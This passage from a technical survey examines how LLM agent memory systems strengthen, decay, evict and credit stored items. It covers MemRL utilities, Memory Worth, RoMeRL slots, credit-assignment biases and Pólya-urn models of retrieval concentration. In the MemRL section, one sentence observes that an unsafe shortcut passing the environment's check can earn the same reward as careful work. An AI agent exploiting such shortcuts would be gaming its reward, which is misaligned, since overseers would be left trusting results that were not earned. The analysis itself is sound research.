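Logan (2026), in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argues that every lookup should change what the system can easily find later. In the version Logan tested, each item the search returns gains strength, and each item that narrowly misses being returned is penalized, to imitate retrieval-induced forgetting. Items that come up together can also become linked. Rarely used items become dormant, but a strong enough cue can still bring them back.

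Logan compared this system with a similarity search that also favoured newer text, and had GPT-4o judge the results. Across 148 queries, the new system won 82 and the baseline won 10. The rest were ties or cases where both failed. The new system's widest margin was on 40 scenarios that stated a fact and then corrected it, where it won 38 and lost one. It was slower than the baseline, taking 1.48 seconds per query against 0.65.

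The result gives little evidence about whether strengthening by use helps, because Logan's system also had links between events, a record of their order and a process that wrote summaries, and no test switched off the strengthening alone. Logan proposes checking directly whether rankings change after repeated queries, but none of the four sets of tests measures this. A newer fact can also outrank the one it corrects without any help from past retrievals. Logan warns that the mechanism could backfire if retrieval keeps strengthening an incorrect memory.

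Better evidence comes from Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*. Their system, REALM, leaves the text of its items alone and changes the links between them. Each link has a weight $w$ between a small minimum and 1, and the search gives a higher score to items it reaches through heavier links. After each question, a model looks at the items the search returned and may add, strengthen or weaken links among them. It states a confidence $c$ for each change, and strengthening then follows

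$$w \leftarrow w + c\,(1 - w).$$

If the model strengthens a link of 0.5 twice with confidence 0.6, the weight rises to 0.8 and then to 0.92. Each step closes 60% of the remaining gap to the maximum, so use can't raise a weight indefinitely, whereas in MemoryBank it can. Weakening moves a weight towards the minimum in the same way. Although the notation includes feedback from the task, the model decides which links to strengthen or weaken based on the question and on which items came up together.

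Song and colleagues ran the same system with and without this step. The step raised accuracy from 73.96% to 75.97% on LoCoMo and from 62.98% to 65.11% on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo, shuffling the order of the questions made little difference. The effect was probably small because few answers depended on links. The initial search found about 85% of the evidence behind correct LoCoMo answers before the software followed any link.

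The LongMemEval gain is about ten questions and is harder to explain. Each LongMemEval question comes with its own chat history, so links that change after one question normally can't help with the next. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) say in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* that this is why they could not test strengthening by use on that benchmark.

In an architecture from Microsoft, an item awaiting processing loses importance exponentially, with a half-life of about 29 days. The software also removes low-value items that have many close neighbours in the store. Neighbours stored after the item count for more than those stored before it (weights of 0.6 and 0.4), because in people new learning disrupts old memories more than the reverse. For 60 minutes after any retrieval, the software can blend new or contradictory information into the retrieved item.

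Summaries, by contrast, start weak and grow stronger. When the software writes a summary, the original record remains available at once, but the summary's activation follows

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - 168)/48}},$$

with $t$ in hours. It begins at 0.03, reaches the retrieval threshold of 0.5 after a week and passes 0.9 within two weeks. The delay is meant to let only stable knowledge guide later reasoning. Kerestecioglu and colleagues describe this maturing as dependent on repeated retrieval, but the formula contains only time.

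They tested the parts of the pipeline that decide what to keep on 13,127 issues from the VS Code software project, with 120,000 comments, label changes and other events. Their measure, retention precision, reflects whether later activity referred to the events the pipeline kept. It rose from 75.4% when the store kept everything to 97.2%, while the store shrank by 58%. Most of the improvement came from removing duplicates. They don't report how many events the pipeline deleted that were needed later, and they didn't have an agent use the memory for a task.

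On LongMemEval with about 50 sessions per question, plain search over the raw history scored 78.4%. Removing duplicates gave 76.8%, and adding the revision window gave 75.8%. These differences are within the margin of error, so the window neither clearly helped nor hurt. The benchmark's users don't contradict themselves between sessions, so the window had little to act on. Every experiment fixed the activation of all items at 1, so none tested the maturing rule. Kerestecioglu and colleagues acknowledge that both mechanisms remain design choices without supporting evidence.

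Some of their results count against a close analogy with human memory. They found the 29-day half-life by tuning on the software project, and concluded that the right decay rate depends on the rhythm of the work. When they used invented conversations to set the importance weights, recency was no better than chance at separating substantive remarks from filler, and its weight fell from a default of 0.25 to 0.019. Small talk can occur at any point in a conversation, so this test doesn't show whether recency predicts what a user will need.

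### Fading and eviction

A faded item stays in the store and can still be retrieved if a later request matches it closely enough. Eviction deletes the item, usually to make room, so no later search can recover it. MemoryBank's curve can lead to either outcome, depending on whether the software uses $R$ to rank items or to delete them.

In Huang's streams of ten facts, recall from a store that kept only the most recent facts rose from 22.7% with room for two facts to 46.8% with room for five and 100% with room for all ten. With room for five, an embedding model did no better than word matching, because every missed fact had already been dropped from the store.

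Huang also compared rules for choosing what to keep. The table shows recall when memory had room for five facts, grouped by how many more facts arrived after the one the question asked about.

| What the store kept | 0–2 later facts | 3–5 later facts | 6–9 later facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most recent facts | 100% | 58.5% | 0% |
| A random selection, dropping the oldest when full | 52.1% | 57.2% | 36.4% |
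| Facts whose words had appeared most often | 93.1% | 45.3% | 11.1% |
| Everything (no limit) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, the random rule did exactly as well as keeping the latest facts, partly because the test covered old and new facts equally often. Real users probably ask more about recent matters, so the test probably understates how useful it is to keep the latest facts.

The limit also held on ordinary English. Huang repeated the comparison with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and mixed sentences from the relevant paragraph with unrelated ones. Embeddings now beat word matching by 6.0 points when the store kept everything, but by only 1.7 points when it kept the latest five sentences. No search method's score exceeded the share of needed sentences still in the store. Keeping sentences with common words preserved 65.3% of the needed sentences, compared with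 53.3% when keeping the most recent sentences, probably because sentences from the same paragraph share vocabulary.

A much larger test by Kerestecioglu and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They ran the test on the longer version of LongMemEval, with 475 sessions per question, and used their full pipeline to select what to keep within a token budget.

| Budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 38.8% |
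| 50,000 tokens | 49.2% |
| 115,000 tokens | 65.6% |
| 200,000 tokens | 70.1% |
| No limit, plain search | 71.2% |

The pipeline could draw on much more than recency, yet at small budgets it deleted a large share of the information needed to answer the questions. At the largest budget, it roughly matched plain search. On this benchmark, forgetting saved space but didn't improve overall accuracy at any budget.

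### A fixed-size memory that learns what to keep

A memory can also have a fixed size without evicting whole items. In *RPMem*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one network to turn each session into a block of numbers and another, called a gate, to mix that block into the existing memory:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot q_t.$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $q_t$ is the block for the new session, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate sets each entry of $z_t$ to a value between 0 and 1. Where that value is 0.9, the result is 90% old memory and 10% new session. A third network turns the result into small additions to the model's weights. The original weights stay fixed, and the model needs no retrieved text.

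Each session's contribution to the memory therefore fades as later sessions are added. If the gate value were always 0.9, 73% of the contribution would remain after three updates. The actual values depend on the new session's content, in a way learned during training. Reading the memory doesn't change it, so memories don't grow stronger with use.

Zhao and colleagues examined what the gate had learned on PERMA, a benchmark that follows users' preferences across ordered sessions. Some sessions introduce a new area of preference, such as travel, and others add detail to an existing area. After one update, the contribution of sessions that introduced an area survived 1.31 times as well as that of sessions that added detail. After 60 updates, the ratio was 6.64. It would have passed ten million if every update had multiplied it by 1.31, so much of the extra protection came at the start. New sessions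 also displaced older material from the same area more than older material from other areas.

These ratios describe how much of a session's numerical contribution survives, not what the model can still answer. Accuracy barely fell, from 86.7% right after the relevant session to 86.5% after further ones. The learned gate reached 85.5% overall, compared with 53.6% for a simple rule that used only the latest session and 45.5% for one that averaged the blocks.

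Part of what the gate learned was specific to its training data. On another benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, a gate trained only on PERMA scored 38.1%, compared with 35.3% for averaging and 45.7% for a gate trained on PersonaMem-v2.

### What the makers of deployed assistants disclose

According to GitHub's documentation, its coding assistant, Copilot, deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may restart whenever Copilot "successfully validates and uses an entry", so retrieving a fact that the current code contradicts shouldn't restart the timer.

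GitHub (2026) described only a 28-day expiry when it announced the feature in January. According to an engineering post from the same month, also by GitHub (2026), the agent could renew a useful memory by checking its references to the code and storing it again. Now, using a memory may be enough to renew it. Users can also ask the agent to forget a memory, but if the memory is held on GitHub's servers, this only votes it down, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Permanent deletion requires a change in GitHub's settings.

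OpenAI discloses less about ChatGPT. Its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists "automatic prioritization" among the possible controls for saved memories but doesn't name the factors. In the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a contributor reported that the help article named two factors, recency and how often the user talks about a topic. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* described an October 2025 update in similar terms. A memory about a sourdough starter that the user hadn't mentioned since June would move down the list but stay saved.

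If those accounts are right, ChatGPT counts how often a user raises a topic, which is evidence of the user's interests. MemoryBank instead counts retrievals, which depend partly on how highly the software already ranked an item.

OpenAI has since come to rely partly on rewriting memories rather than ranking them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that saved memories tend to go stale, and describes a background process that changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over. Ranking by recency or frequency could not make this correction, because the plan goes out of date the day the trip ends, even if the software retrieved it that morning.

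## How does feedback on results change a memory's value, and when does it reward the wrong one?

Many agents find out how a task went, for example whether a program passed its tests or a purchase matched the instruction. A memory system can use these results to give each stored item a utility, a number that estimates how well tasks go when the item is in the context. Xiong and colleagues used such a number only to delete items. Newer systems also use it to decide what to retrieve.

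A result applies to a whole task, and the software has usually retrieved several items for that task. If they all receive credit, an item can build up a high utility without ever having helped.

### How MemRL learns a utility

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores each item as a triplet: an intent, which is an embedding of the request the agent was handling; an experience, which records or summarises what the agent did; and a utility $Q$, which is a single number. The model's weights stay fixed, so all the learning happens in the store.

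When a new request arrives, the software compares its embedding with the stored intents. It drops every item below a minimum cosine similarity and keeps a short list of the closest ones. If nothing passes the minimum, the model works without memory. The software then re-ranks the list by

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of utility against similarity. The hats mean that the software has rescaled each quantity by subtracting the list's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose three items have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and utilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. Similarity alone would put the 0.90 item on top. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 0, 0.61 and −0.61, so the item with a utility of 0.9 overtakes it. The highest-scoring few go into the context.

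After the task, the environment returns a reward $r$, and the software updates every item that was in the context:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves an item's utility. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an item that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.65 after one success and about 0.76 after another. A failure then lowers it to 0.53. Older results count for less, and the latest ten carry 97% of the weight. After the update, a model summarises the new attempt, and the software stores the summary with a starting utility. The reward reflects only what the environment checks, so an unsafe shortcut that passes the check can raise a utility as much as careful work does.

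Zhang and colleagues compared MemRL with several other systems on programming tasks, operating-system and database tasks, ALFWorld, and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Of the other systems, MemP did best on average. It turns past attempts into step-by-step instructions and maintains them by fixed rules. Over ten passes through the same tasks, MemRL solved 79.8% of them at least once, against 76.0% for MemP. The researchers also froze the memory stores and tested the agents on new tasks, leaving out Humanity's Last Exam. MemRL scored 79.4% and MemP 76.6%.

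MemRL's largest gains over MemP in the repeated tasks were 6.2 points, on both ALFWorld and the operating-system tasks. Its advantage on ALFWorld is smaller than that suggests, because Mem0 came within 1.2 points of MemRL. Weighting similarity and utility equally worked best. Results stopped improving early with similarity alone and were unstable with utility alone.

A later comparison by an overlapping team is less favourable to MemRL. In *MemQ*, Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran MemRL and MemP on five benchmarks of interactive, coding and agent tasks. On the last pass through the practised tasks, MemRL scored 67.3% and MemP 63.7%. On new tasks they scored 53.2% and 53.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Learned utilities thus seem to help most when an agent repeats the same tasks.

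Zhang and colleagues also found that an item's utility predicts task success. Tasks succeeded 21.5% of the time with items in the lowest utility range and 88.1% of the time with items in the highest. But this pattern would also appear if the items made no difference and some were used on easier tasks.

### What the convergence argument assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected utility approaches a fixed target. For one task paired with one item, let $\beta$ be the average reward when the agent does that task with that item. After $t$ updates,

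$$\mathbb{E}[Q_t] - \beta = (1-\alpha)^t\,(Q_0 - \beta),$$

so with $\alpha = 0.3$ each update removes 30% of the expected error. The proof assumes that the model and the grader never change, that tasks come from a fixed distribution, and that the agent keeps using the pair for ever.

The expected utility converges, but the utility itself keeps fluctuating, with a variance that tends to $\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$ times the variance of the reward. If an item's tasks succeed half the time and $\alpha = 0.3$, the standard deviation is about 0.21. Two equally good items can therefore have considerably different utilities because of a few recent results.

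The proof also covers a simpler system than the one Zhang and colleagues tested. It assumes the agent retrieves one item per task, while the best setting in their test of retrieval size was three. Each triplet also has a single utility for all the tasks that retrieve it, and the mix of those tasks shifts as changing utilities alter the rankings. To account for this shift, they describe ranking and updating as alternating steps that improve a shared objective until both stabilise. The ideal ranking in that argument picks items at random, with better odds for higher utilities. The real system always takes the highest-scoring items, so an item that never ranks among them stops receiving updates, and the assumption that every item keeps being used indefinitely fails for it.

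Even if every assumption held, $\beta$ would measure how well the agent does with the item present, not how much worse the agent would do without it.

### Memory Worth, the share of successes

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a simpler number. Memory Worth is the share of successes among the tasks for which the software retrieved an item:

$$\text{MW}(m) = \frac{\text{successes with } m}{\text{successes with } m + \text{failures with } m}.$$

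An item with no retrievals gets a share of 0.5. A weighted version assigns more of the credit or blame for each result to the items that best matched the request. Unlike MemRL's utility, the share counts old and new results equally, so it is steadier but slower to change when an item goes out of date.

The software counts successes and failures separately because their ratio doesn't show how much evidence there is. Eighty successes and twenty failures give 0.8, and so do eight and two. Simsek suggests acting only on items with enough retrievals, and the experiments set the minimum at ten. An item counts as high-value above 0.6, low-value below 0.4, and mixed in between. An item with too few retrievals stays "uncertain", and the software shouldn't delete it on that evidence.

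Under Simsek's theorem, Memory Worth converges with probability 1 to the chance of success when the software retrieves the item. The theorem assumes that tasks and retrieval behaviour are stable, that the item always has some minimum chance of retrieval, and that its success rate when retrieved is the same in every episode. It also requires that each result be a plain success or failure and that no retrieval have a weight close to zero.

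Simsek also assumes that, given the history so far, retrieving the item is independent of the result. Taken literally, this would make the measure useless, because every item would converge to the same success rate. With equal weights, the proof doesn't need this assumption, because it relies on the constant success rate instead.

Simsek states that the limit measures association and does not establish causation. In the first experiment, association and causation happened to agree. A simulated store held 100 items with true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the software retrieved eight at random for each task. The chance of success was the average utility of those eight, plus noise. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true utility reached 0.66 after 2,000 tasks and 0.89 after 10,000.

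This simulation retrieves items at random, so it resembles a randomised trial, in which no item is favoured by being retrieved with better items or for easier tasks. It also used a lot of data, retrieving each item about 800 times. Because eight items share each result, their values end up close together. When an item with a utility of 0.9 is retrieved with seven that average 0.5, the task succeeds only 55% of the time.

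### Other sources of feedback

Some designs avoid sharing one reward among all the retrieved items, while others spread the reward further. *In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes Reflective Memory Management, a system for long-running conversations that gets a separate signal for each item by having the model cite the memories behind its answer. A search returns 20 items, and a small network picks five of them for the context. The network receives a reward of +1 for each of the five that the model cites and −1 for each that it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network's weights, so the system learns how to choose items instead of learning a utility for each one. A citation is evidence that the model used an item, not that the answer was right, so a false memory cited in a wrong answer still produces a reward of +1.

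MemQ gives credit to memories that helped indirectly. Suppose the agent uses item A while producing item B, and later succeeds at a task with B in the context. MemRL would update only B. MemQ records which items were in the context when the agent produced each new one, and sends part of the update back along these links. For an item $m$ that the software retrieved directly, the update follows the error

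$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m),$$

where $m_{\text{new}}$ is the item the agent has just produced and $\gamma$ sets how much its utility counts. An ancestor $d$ links back receives the same error multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^d$. (This $\lambda$ controls how fast credit fades and is unrelated to MemRL's.) With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an item one link back gets 45% of the error, and an item two links back gets 20%.

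On new tasks in the five benchmarks, MemQ averaged 56.2%, ahead of MemP and MemRL. When Liao and colleagues stopped the error from reaching ancestors, success on new tasks fell by 8.6, 4.4 and 4.9 points on the three benchmarks they checked. MemQ led the best rival by less than one point on each of three sets of multiple-choice questions, which leave less room for reusing procedures. Items retrieved together still share the same reward. The links show only that an older item was in the context when the agent produced a newer one, so MemQ can also pass undeserved credit back to ancestors.

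EARM, the system in *The Retriever Should Remember* (Feng, Ding and Fan, 2026), ranks items by a language model's relevance judgements instead of task results. The model scores how relevant an item is to a question, and EARM saves the score and predicts missing scores from patterns in the saved ones, much as a film site predicts ratings. On LoCoMo, with ten items in the context, EARM reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for similarity search. Having the model score all 200 candidates for every question raised accuracy to 91.6% but took about four times as many scoring calls. Because each score belongs to a question and an item together, EARM can rank an item high for one kind of question and low for another, which a single utility score per item can't do. However, any errors in the model's judgements carry over into EARM's predictions.

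### One result shared among several items

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MemRL's updates are ambiguous when several items were in the context. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, give the problem a precise form. They define four quantities for an item:

- The observed utility, $\mu$, is the average result over the tasks for which the software retrieved the item.
- $v^1$ is the average result if an experimenter forced the item into the context, and $v^0$ is the average if the experimenter kept it out. The tasks and the rest of the context stay the same in both cases.
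- The marginal utility, $\theta = v^1 - v^0$, is the difference the item makes.
- The attribution bias, $a = \mu - v^1$, is the part of the observed utility that comes from the item's circumstances, such as the company it keeps or the tasks that retrieve it.

Let $\hat{Q}$ be a plain average of $n$ independent results with variance $\sigma^2$. Yang and colleagues show that its expected squared error is

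$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q}-v^1)^2\big] = a^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q}-\theta)^2\big] = (v^0+a)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Retrieving the item more often shrinks only the last term, so the bias remains however long the agent runs. The left-hand equation treats $\hat{Q}$ as an estimate of how well tasks go with the item. The right-hand equation treats it as an estimate of the item's own contribution, so the agent's success without the item also counts as error.

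Suppose a useful item is in the context for half of all tasks, regardless of how hard they are. The agent succeeds 80% of the time with it and 30% of the time without it. A second item has no effect, but the software retrieves it only alongside the useful one.

| Quantity | Useful item | Useless item |
|---|---|---|
| Observed utility, $\mu$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Result with the item forced in, $v^1$ | 0.80 | 0.55 |
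| Result with the item kept out, $v^0$ | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Marginal utility, $\theta$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attribution bias, $a$ | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent succeeds at its overall rate, (0.80 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.55, whether the useless item is forced in or out. But the software retrieves the useless item only when the useful one is also present, so its utility tends to 0.80, the same as the useful item's. After 10 retrievals, the squared error in estimating $v^1$ for the useless item is 0.0625 from bias plus 0.016 from chance. After 1,000, the chance part falls to 0.00016, but the bias part is still 0.0625.

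Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. An item is in the trap if its observed utility exceeds $v^0$ even though its marginal utility is zero or negative. The system then retrieves it more readily, including for tasks where it displaces something better. Those tasks can also reveal the problem, because the item's observed utility falls when it is retrieved without the useful item. If that happened in a fifth of its retrievals, its utility would settle at about 0.70 instead of 0.80. This is still well above 0.55, so the item would stay in the trap.

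The useless item's marginal utility is zero whichever contexts the comparison holds fixed, but the size of the bias depends on that choice. In tasks where the agent retrieved both items, it succeeds 80% of the time with or without the useless one, so $v^1$ and $v^0$ are both 0.80 and the bias disappears.

### Simulations of mistaken credit

Simsek tested a very similar case in another simulated store of 100 items, where an "anchor" had a true utility of 0.90 and a "hitchhiker" had 0.05. When the software always retrieved them together, both ended with a Memory Worth of about 0.49. When it retrieved the anchor without the hitchhiker in 10% of cases, the values were 0.496 and 0.490. Simsek saw a meaningful separation only when that share reached 30%, and warns that this threshold is specific to the simulation.

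When the anchor was always retrieved without the hitchhiker, its value reached 0.546. It had probably already levelled off there, although Simsek describes it as still rising toward 0.90. If success depends on the average utility of eight items, as in the first experiment, the anchor's limit is 0.55 beside seven average items and 0.49 beside the hitchhiker and six average items. By the same arithmetic, the gap between the anchor's value and the hitchhiker's grows steadily with the share of separate retrievals, with no threshold at 30%. The hitchhiker's value stays at 0.49 as long as the software retrieves it only with the anchor, so retrieving the anchor separately improves the ranking without correcting the hitchhiker's value.

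Task difficulty can distort the measure even more. Simsek gave 30 specialist items a high utility of 0.85, but the software retrieved them only for hard tasks, where the base rate of success was 28%. The other 70 items had utilities spread between 0 and 1 and also appeared on easy tasks, where the base rate was 78%. The correlation between Memory Worth and true utility was −0.33, so using Memory Worth to choose items would have favoured worse ones. Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to +0.14, far below the 0.89 of the first experiment. A real agent would also have to work out for itself which tasks are hard.

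The last experiment stored 20 real sentences and retrieved them with an ordinary embedding search. The software scored a task as a success if the retrieved sentences contained the right keywords. One sentence stated facts about Czechoslovakia that stopped being correct after task 100. Its Memory Worth fell from 0.97 to about 0.40 by task 500 and to 0.17 by task 3,000, so the measure detected a stale item.

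The feedback failed to identify a useless memory. A sentence about reversing a list in Python, which some tasks needed, and a sentence about Python lists in general, which didn't help with those tasks, both ended with a value of 0.77. The search retrieved both for the same questions because their meanings are close. Similarity search alone therefore creates the conditions for crediting the wrong memory. No language model acted on the sentences in this test, so it shows how the values behave, not how an agent would perform.

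### RoMeRL's exploration test and four slots

An obvious response to thin or misleading evidence is to try neglected items more often. Yang and colleagues tested this by having an agent go through 500 operating-system tasks ten times. After the first round, they removed the useful content from 10% of the stored items but kept the titles, so that the search would still find them. They ran MemRL both unmodified and with an exploration bonus for rarely used items.

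| System | Success in round 10 | Average upward updates to emptied items | Emptied items in the final store |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with exploration | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

Yang and colleagues report that exploration gave feedback to more of the stored items but lowered performance. The agent succeeded on four fewer tasks out of 500, which chance could easily explain. The near doubling of upward utility updates is clearer evidence. Items with no content gained utility because they were in the context when the agent succeeded for other reasons.

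The last column also shows that MemRL's feedback did little to remove the bad items. Their share fell from 10% because the store grew. If the agent stores one new item per task, 50 emptied items among 500 become 50 among 5,000 after ten rounds, or 1.00%. The actual share ended slightly higher because the agent copied empty actions from retrieved items into new ones, and exploration made this happen more often.

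RoMeRL instead limits how many utilities there are to learn. For each task it keeps at most four items, each in a slot with a fixed role:

- the most efficient successful attempt so far
- the earliest success that followed a failure
- the failed attempt with the highest utility, if that utility has risen above its starting value
- the most recent failure

A new attempt either replaces the item in a slot or doesn't enter the active store. The replacement inherits the slot's utility, which is then adjusted by MemRL's update rule. Keeping failed attempts makes sense because a note on what went wrong can help later. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a reflection on a failed attempt to set up a user account helped with a similar task involving different users and folders.

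Each utility gets more feedback when there are fewer of them. On the operating-system tasks, 44.9% of MemRL's items had received no update by the end, compared with 9.0% of RoMeRL's. The average number of updates per item rose from about 5 with MemRL to 30 with RoMeRL. Across operating-system and database tasks, ALFWorld and AppWorld, RoMeRL averaged 75.3% and MemRL 72.4%. More than half of that gain came from two of ALFWorld's six task types, and RoMeRL was slightly behind on one of the two AppWorld measures.

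RoMeRL's improvement seems to depend on which items it keeps, not just on how many. Yang and colleagues also limited MemRL to four items per task, replacing the item with the fewest updates whenever a new one arrived. This version scored 80.6% on the operating-system tasks and 64.5% on the database tasks, while RoMeRL scored 82.4% and 68.0%.

The slots don't solve the credit problem, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. All the retrieved items still share one reward, so a useless item can gain utility from the items retrieved with it until something replaces it. They derive a limit on how many slots hold useless items at any time, but it depends on how often slots gain and lose such items, and they didn't measure those rates. A replacement also starts with its predecessor's utility. The design relies on seeing the same task repeatedly, which the ten rounds guaranteed. If a user asks once for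 a hotel in Lisbon and later for a flight to Oslo, each set of slots gets very little feedback.

### Measuring what one item changes

The direct way to measure an item's marginal utility is to run the same situation with and without it. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in ALFWorld, which can restore an exact earlier state. The items were pieces of the agent's history within the current task, such as a failed action or a place it had already searched, rather than lessons from earlier sessions.

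In 1,041 such comparisons, 86.9% showed no measurable change in behaviour. The average effect was 0.176 when the agent had run into a failure and 0.029 otherwise. An item's similarity to the current situation was almost uncorrelated with its effect (−0.011). If the same is true of stored lessons, a rule that credits every retrieved item after a success mostly rewards items that made no difference.

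Guo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict these measured effects and used it to choose what went into the context. With room for 500 tokens of history, the agent completed 86.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 65.7% when keyword matching chose the items. With 750 tokens, it completed 90.3%, compared with 81.3% for keyword matching.

Removing one item at a time can make useful items look useless. If two items contain the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore measured each item's effect alongside different selections of other items. The method also requires an environment that software can restore to an earlier state, so it can't replay a conversation with a customer or a payment that has gone through.

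Most deployed agents have only a log of what the software retrieved and how each task ended. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that such a log can't determine any item's value if the software retrieves the same number of items every time. Suppose it always retrieves two, and the chance of success is a baseline plus the value of each item. A success rate of 0.6 could come from a baseline of 0.3 and values of 0.2 and 0.1, or from a baseline of 0.5 and values of 0.1 and 0. Lowering the value of every item in the store by 0.1 and raising the baseline by 0.2 leaves the predicted success rate unchanged for every entry in the log, so collecting more entries doesn't help.

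In both versions, one item is worth 0.1 more than the other. When values simply add up like this, a log is enough to work out which items are better, provided the software has retrieved them in enough different combinations, but not whether an item helps at all. A system needs that information before deleting an item. If the software has always retrieved two items together, only the sum of their values is knowable, though a running average such as MemRL's still gives each one a number.

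Behnam checked 55 set-ups across 14 standard memory benchmarks and found that the log did not determine the value of a single item in any of them. The proposed remedy, LEDGER, varies how many items the software retrieves and fills some of the places with relevant items it has rarely used. It treats items with identical retrieval histories as one, estimates the values that the log does determine, and reports the rest as "undetermined". On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the share of items with a determined value rose from 0.1% to 79.7% when all the questions shared one store. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points there and rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo.

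A determined value can still be wrong if the assumptions behind it fail. LEDGER's error margins are valid only if past results don't influence what the software retrieves, so they don't apply to a system like MemRL, which uses utilities to guide its search. The prediction errors must also average zero for every retrieved set. Simsek's specialist memories would break that condition because the software retrieved them only for hard tasks, and LEDGER would count the difficulty of those tasks against them.

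## Does repeated retrieval concentrate influence on a few memories?

In many systems, retrieving an item makes the system more likely to retrieve it again. Generative Agents renews the item's recency, MemoryBank raises its strength, and MemRL raises its utility if the task succeeds. An item that is retrieved often early on, even by luck, may therefore continue to be retrieved more often than others. Whether this happens depends on how much each retrieval raises the chance of the next one, and on whether bad results can lower that chance.

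### An urn with two equally good items

The simplest model of this process is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

Suppose a memory store holds two equally good items, each with a starting weight of 1. For every task, the software retrieves one item, with probability proportional to its weight, and then adds 1 to that item's weight. Both items are equally likely to be retrieved first. Whichever is retrieved then holds two thirds of the total weight, so it has a two-thirds chance of being retrieved next.

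Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of times the software has retrieved the two items after $t$ tasks. Any particular order of these retrievals has probability $a!\,b!/(t+1)!$, and there are $t!/(a!\,b!)$ such orders. The chance of that split is therefore

$$\frac{t!}{a!\,b!} \cdot \frac{a!\,b!}{(t+1)!} = \frac{1}{t+1},$$

which is the same for every split. After two tasks, for example, splits of 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 each have a probability of one third. According to a theorem in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, each item's share eventually settles at a fixed value, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. So half the time, one of two equally good items ends up with more than three quarters of all retrievals.

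Chance matters most in the early retrievals. The first retrieval raises the retrieved item's share of the weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while the thousandth changes either item's share by less than 0.001. If one of the two items gets eight of the first ten retrievals, the other has only about a 3% chance of taking a lasting lead.

The outcome changes if the odds grow faster or slower than the number of retrievals. In the table, $x$ is an item's weight from the example above.

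| Odds of retrieval | Next chance for an item with 80% of the weight | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $\sqrt{x}$ | 67% | Equal shares |
| Proportional to $x$ | 80% | Any split, all equally likely |
| Proportional to $x^2$ | 94% | One item gets all but a finite number of retrievals |
| The highest $x$ always wins | 100% | The first item retrieved gets every later retrieval |

*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives Herman Rubin's condition for one item to take over. If the odds of retrieval are proportional to $W(x)$, this happens when the sum of $1/W(x)$ over all $x$ is finite. Suppose each item has a clock whose average wait before the next ring is $1/W(x)$, and the software retrieves the item when its clock rings. If the average waits add up to a finite total, one clock will ring infinitely many times while the other has rung only finitely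 many. For $x^2$ the sum is 1.64, and in 54% of runs the item retrieved first is also retrieved every time after that. If $W(x)$ grows slowly enough that the leader's next chance is smaller than its current share, the shares drift back together. *Positive reinforced generalized time-dependent Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2022) describes the same levelling for any number of competitors.

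An agent can behave like the original urn even if its software has no rule that strengthens items. Suppose the record of the Lisbon guesthouse leads the agent to book another guesthouse at a similar price. The software stores that booking too, just as the urn gains another ball of the same colour, so the next search can find two such records.

The urn is a model, not a measurement of any agent. Real items differ in quality, compete only when they match the same request, and are usually scored on more than past use. But when the same request recurs, a system that always retrieves the highest-scoring items most closely resembles the last row of the table.

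### Measuring how uneven memory use becomes

Song and Cai (2027), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, looked for concentration in artificial networks of 100 to 1,000 connected states. An agent moved from state to state, stored each move, and retrieved earlier moves to predict where the next action would lead. In some runs it moved at random, and in others a language model chose the actions.

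Their audit counts the visits to each state and keeps only states above a certain number of visits, requiring at least 100 such states. It fits these counts with a truncated power law, in which the number of states with at least $N$ visits falls as a power of $N$ and then more steeply for the largest counts. It then generates artificial datasets from the fitted curve. The curve passes if at least 10% of them fit it as badly as the real counts do.

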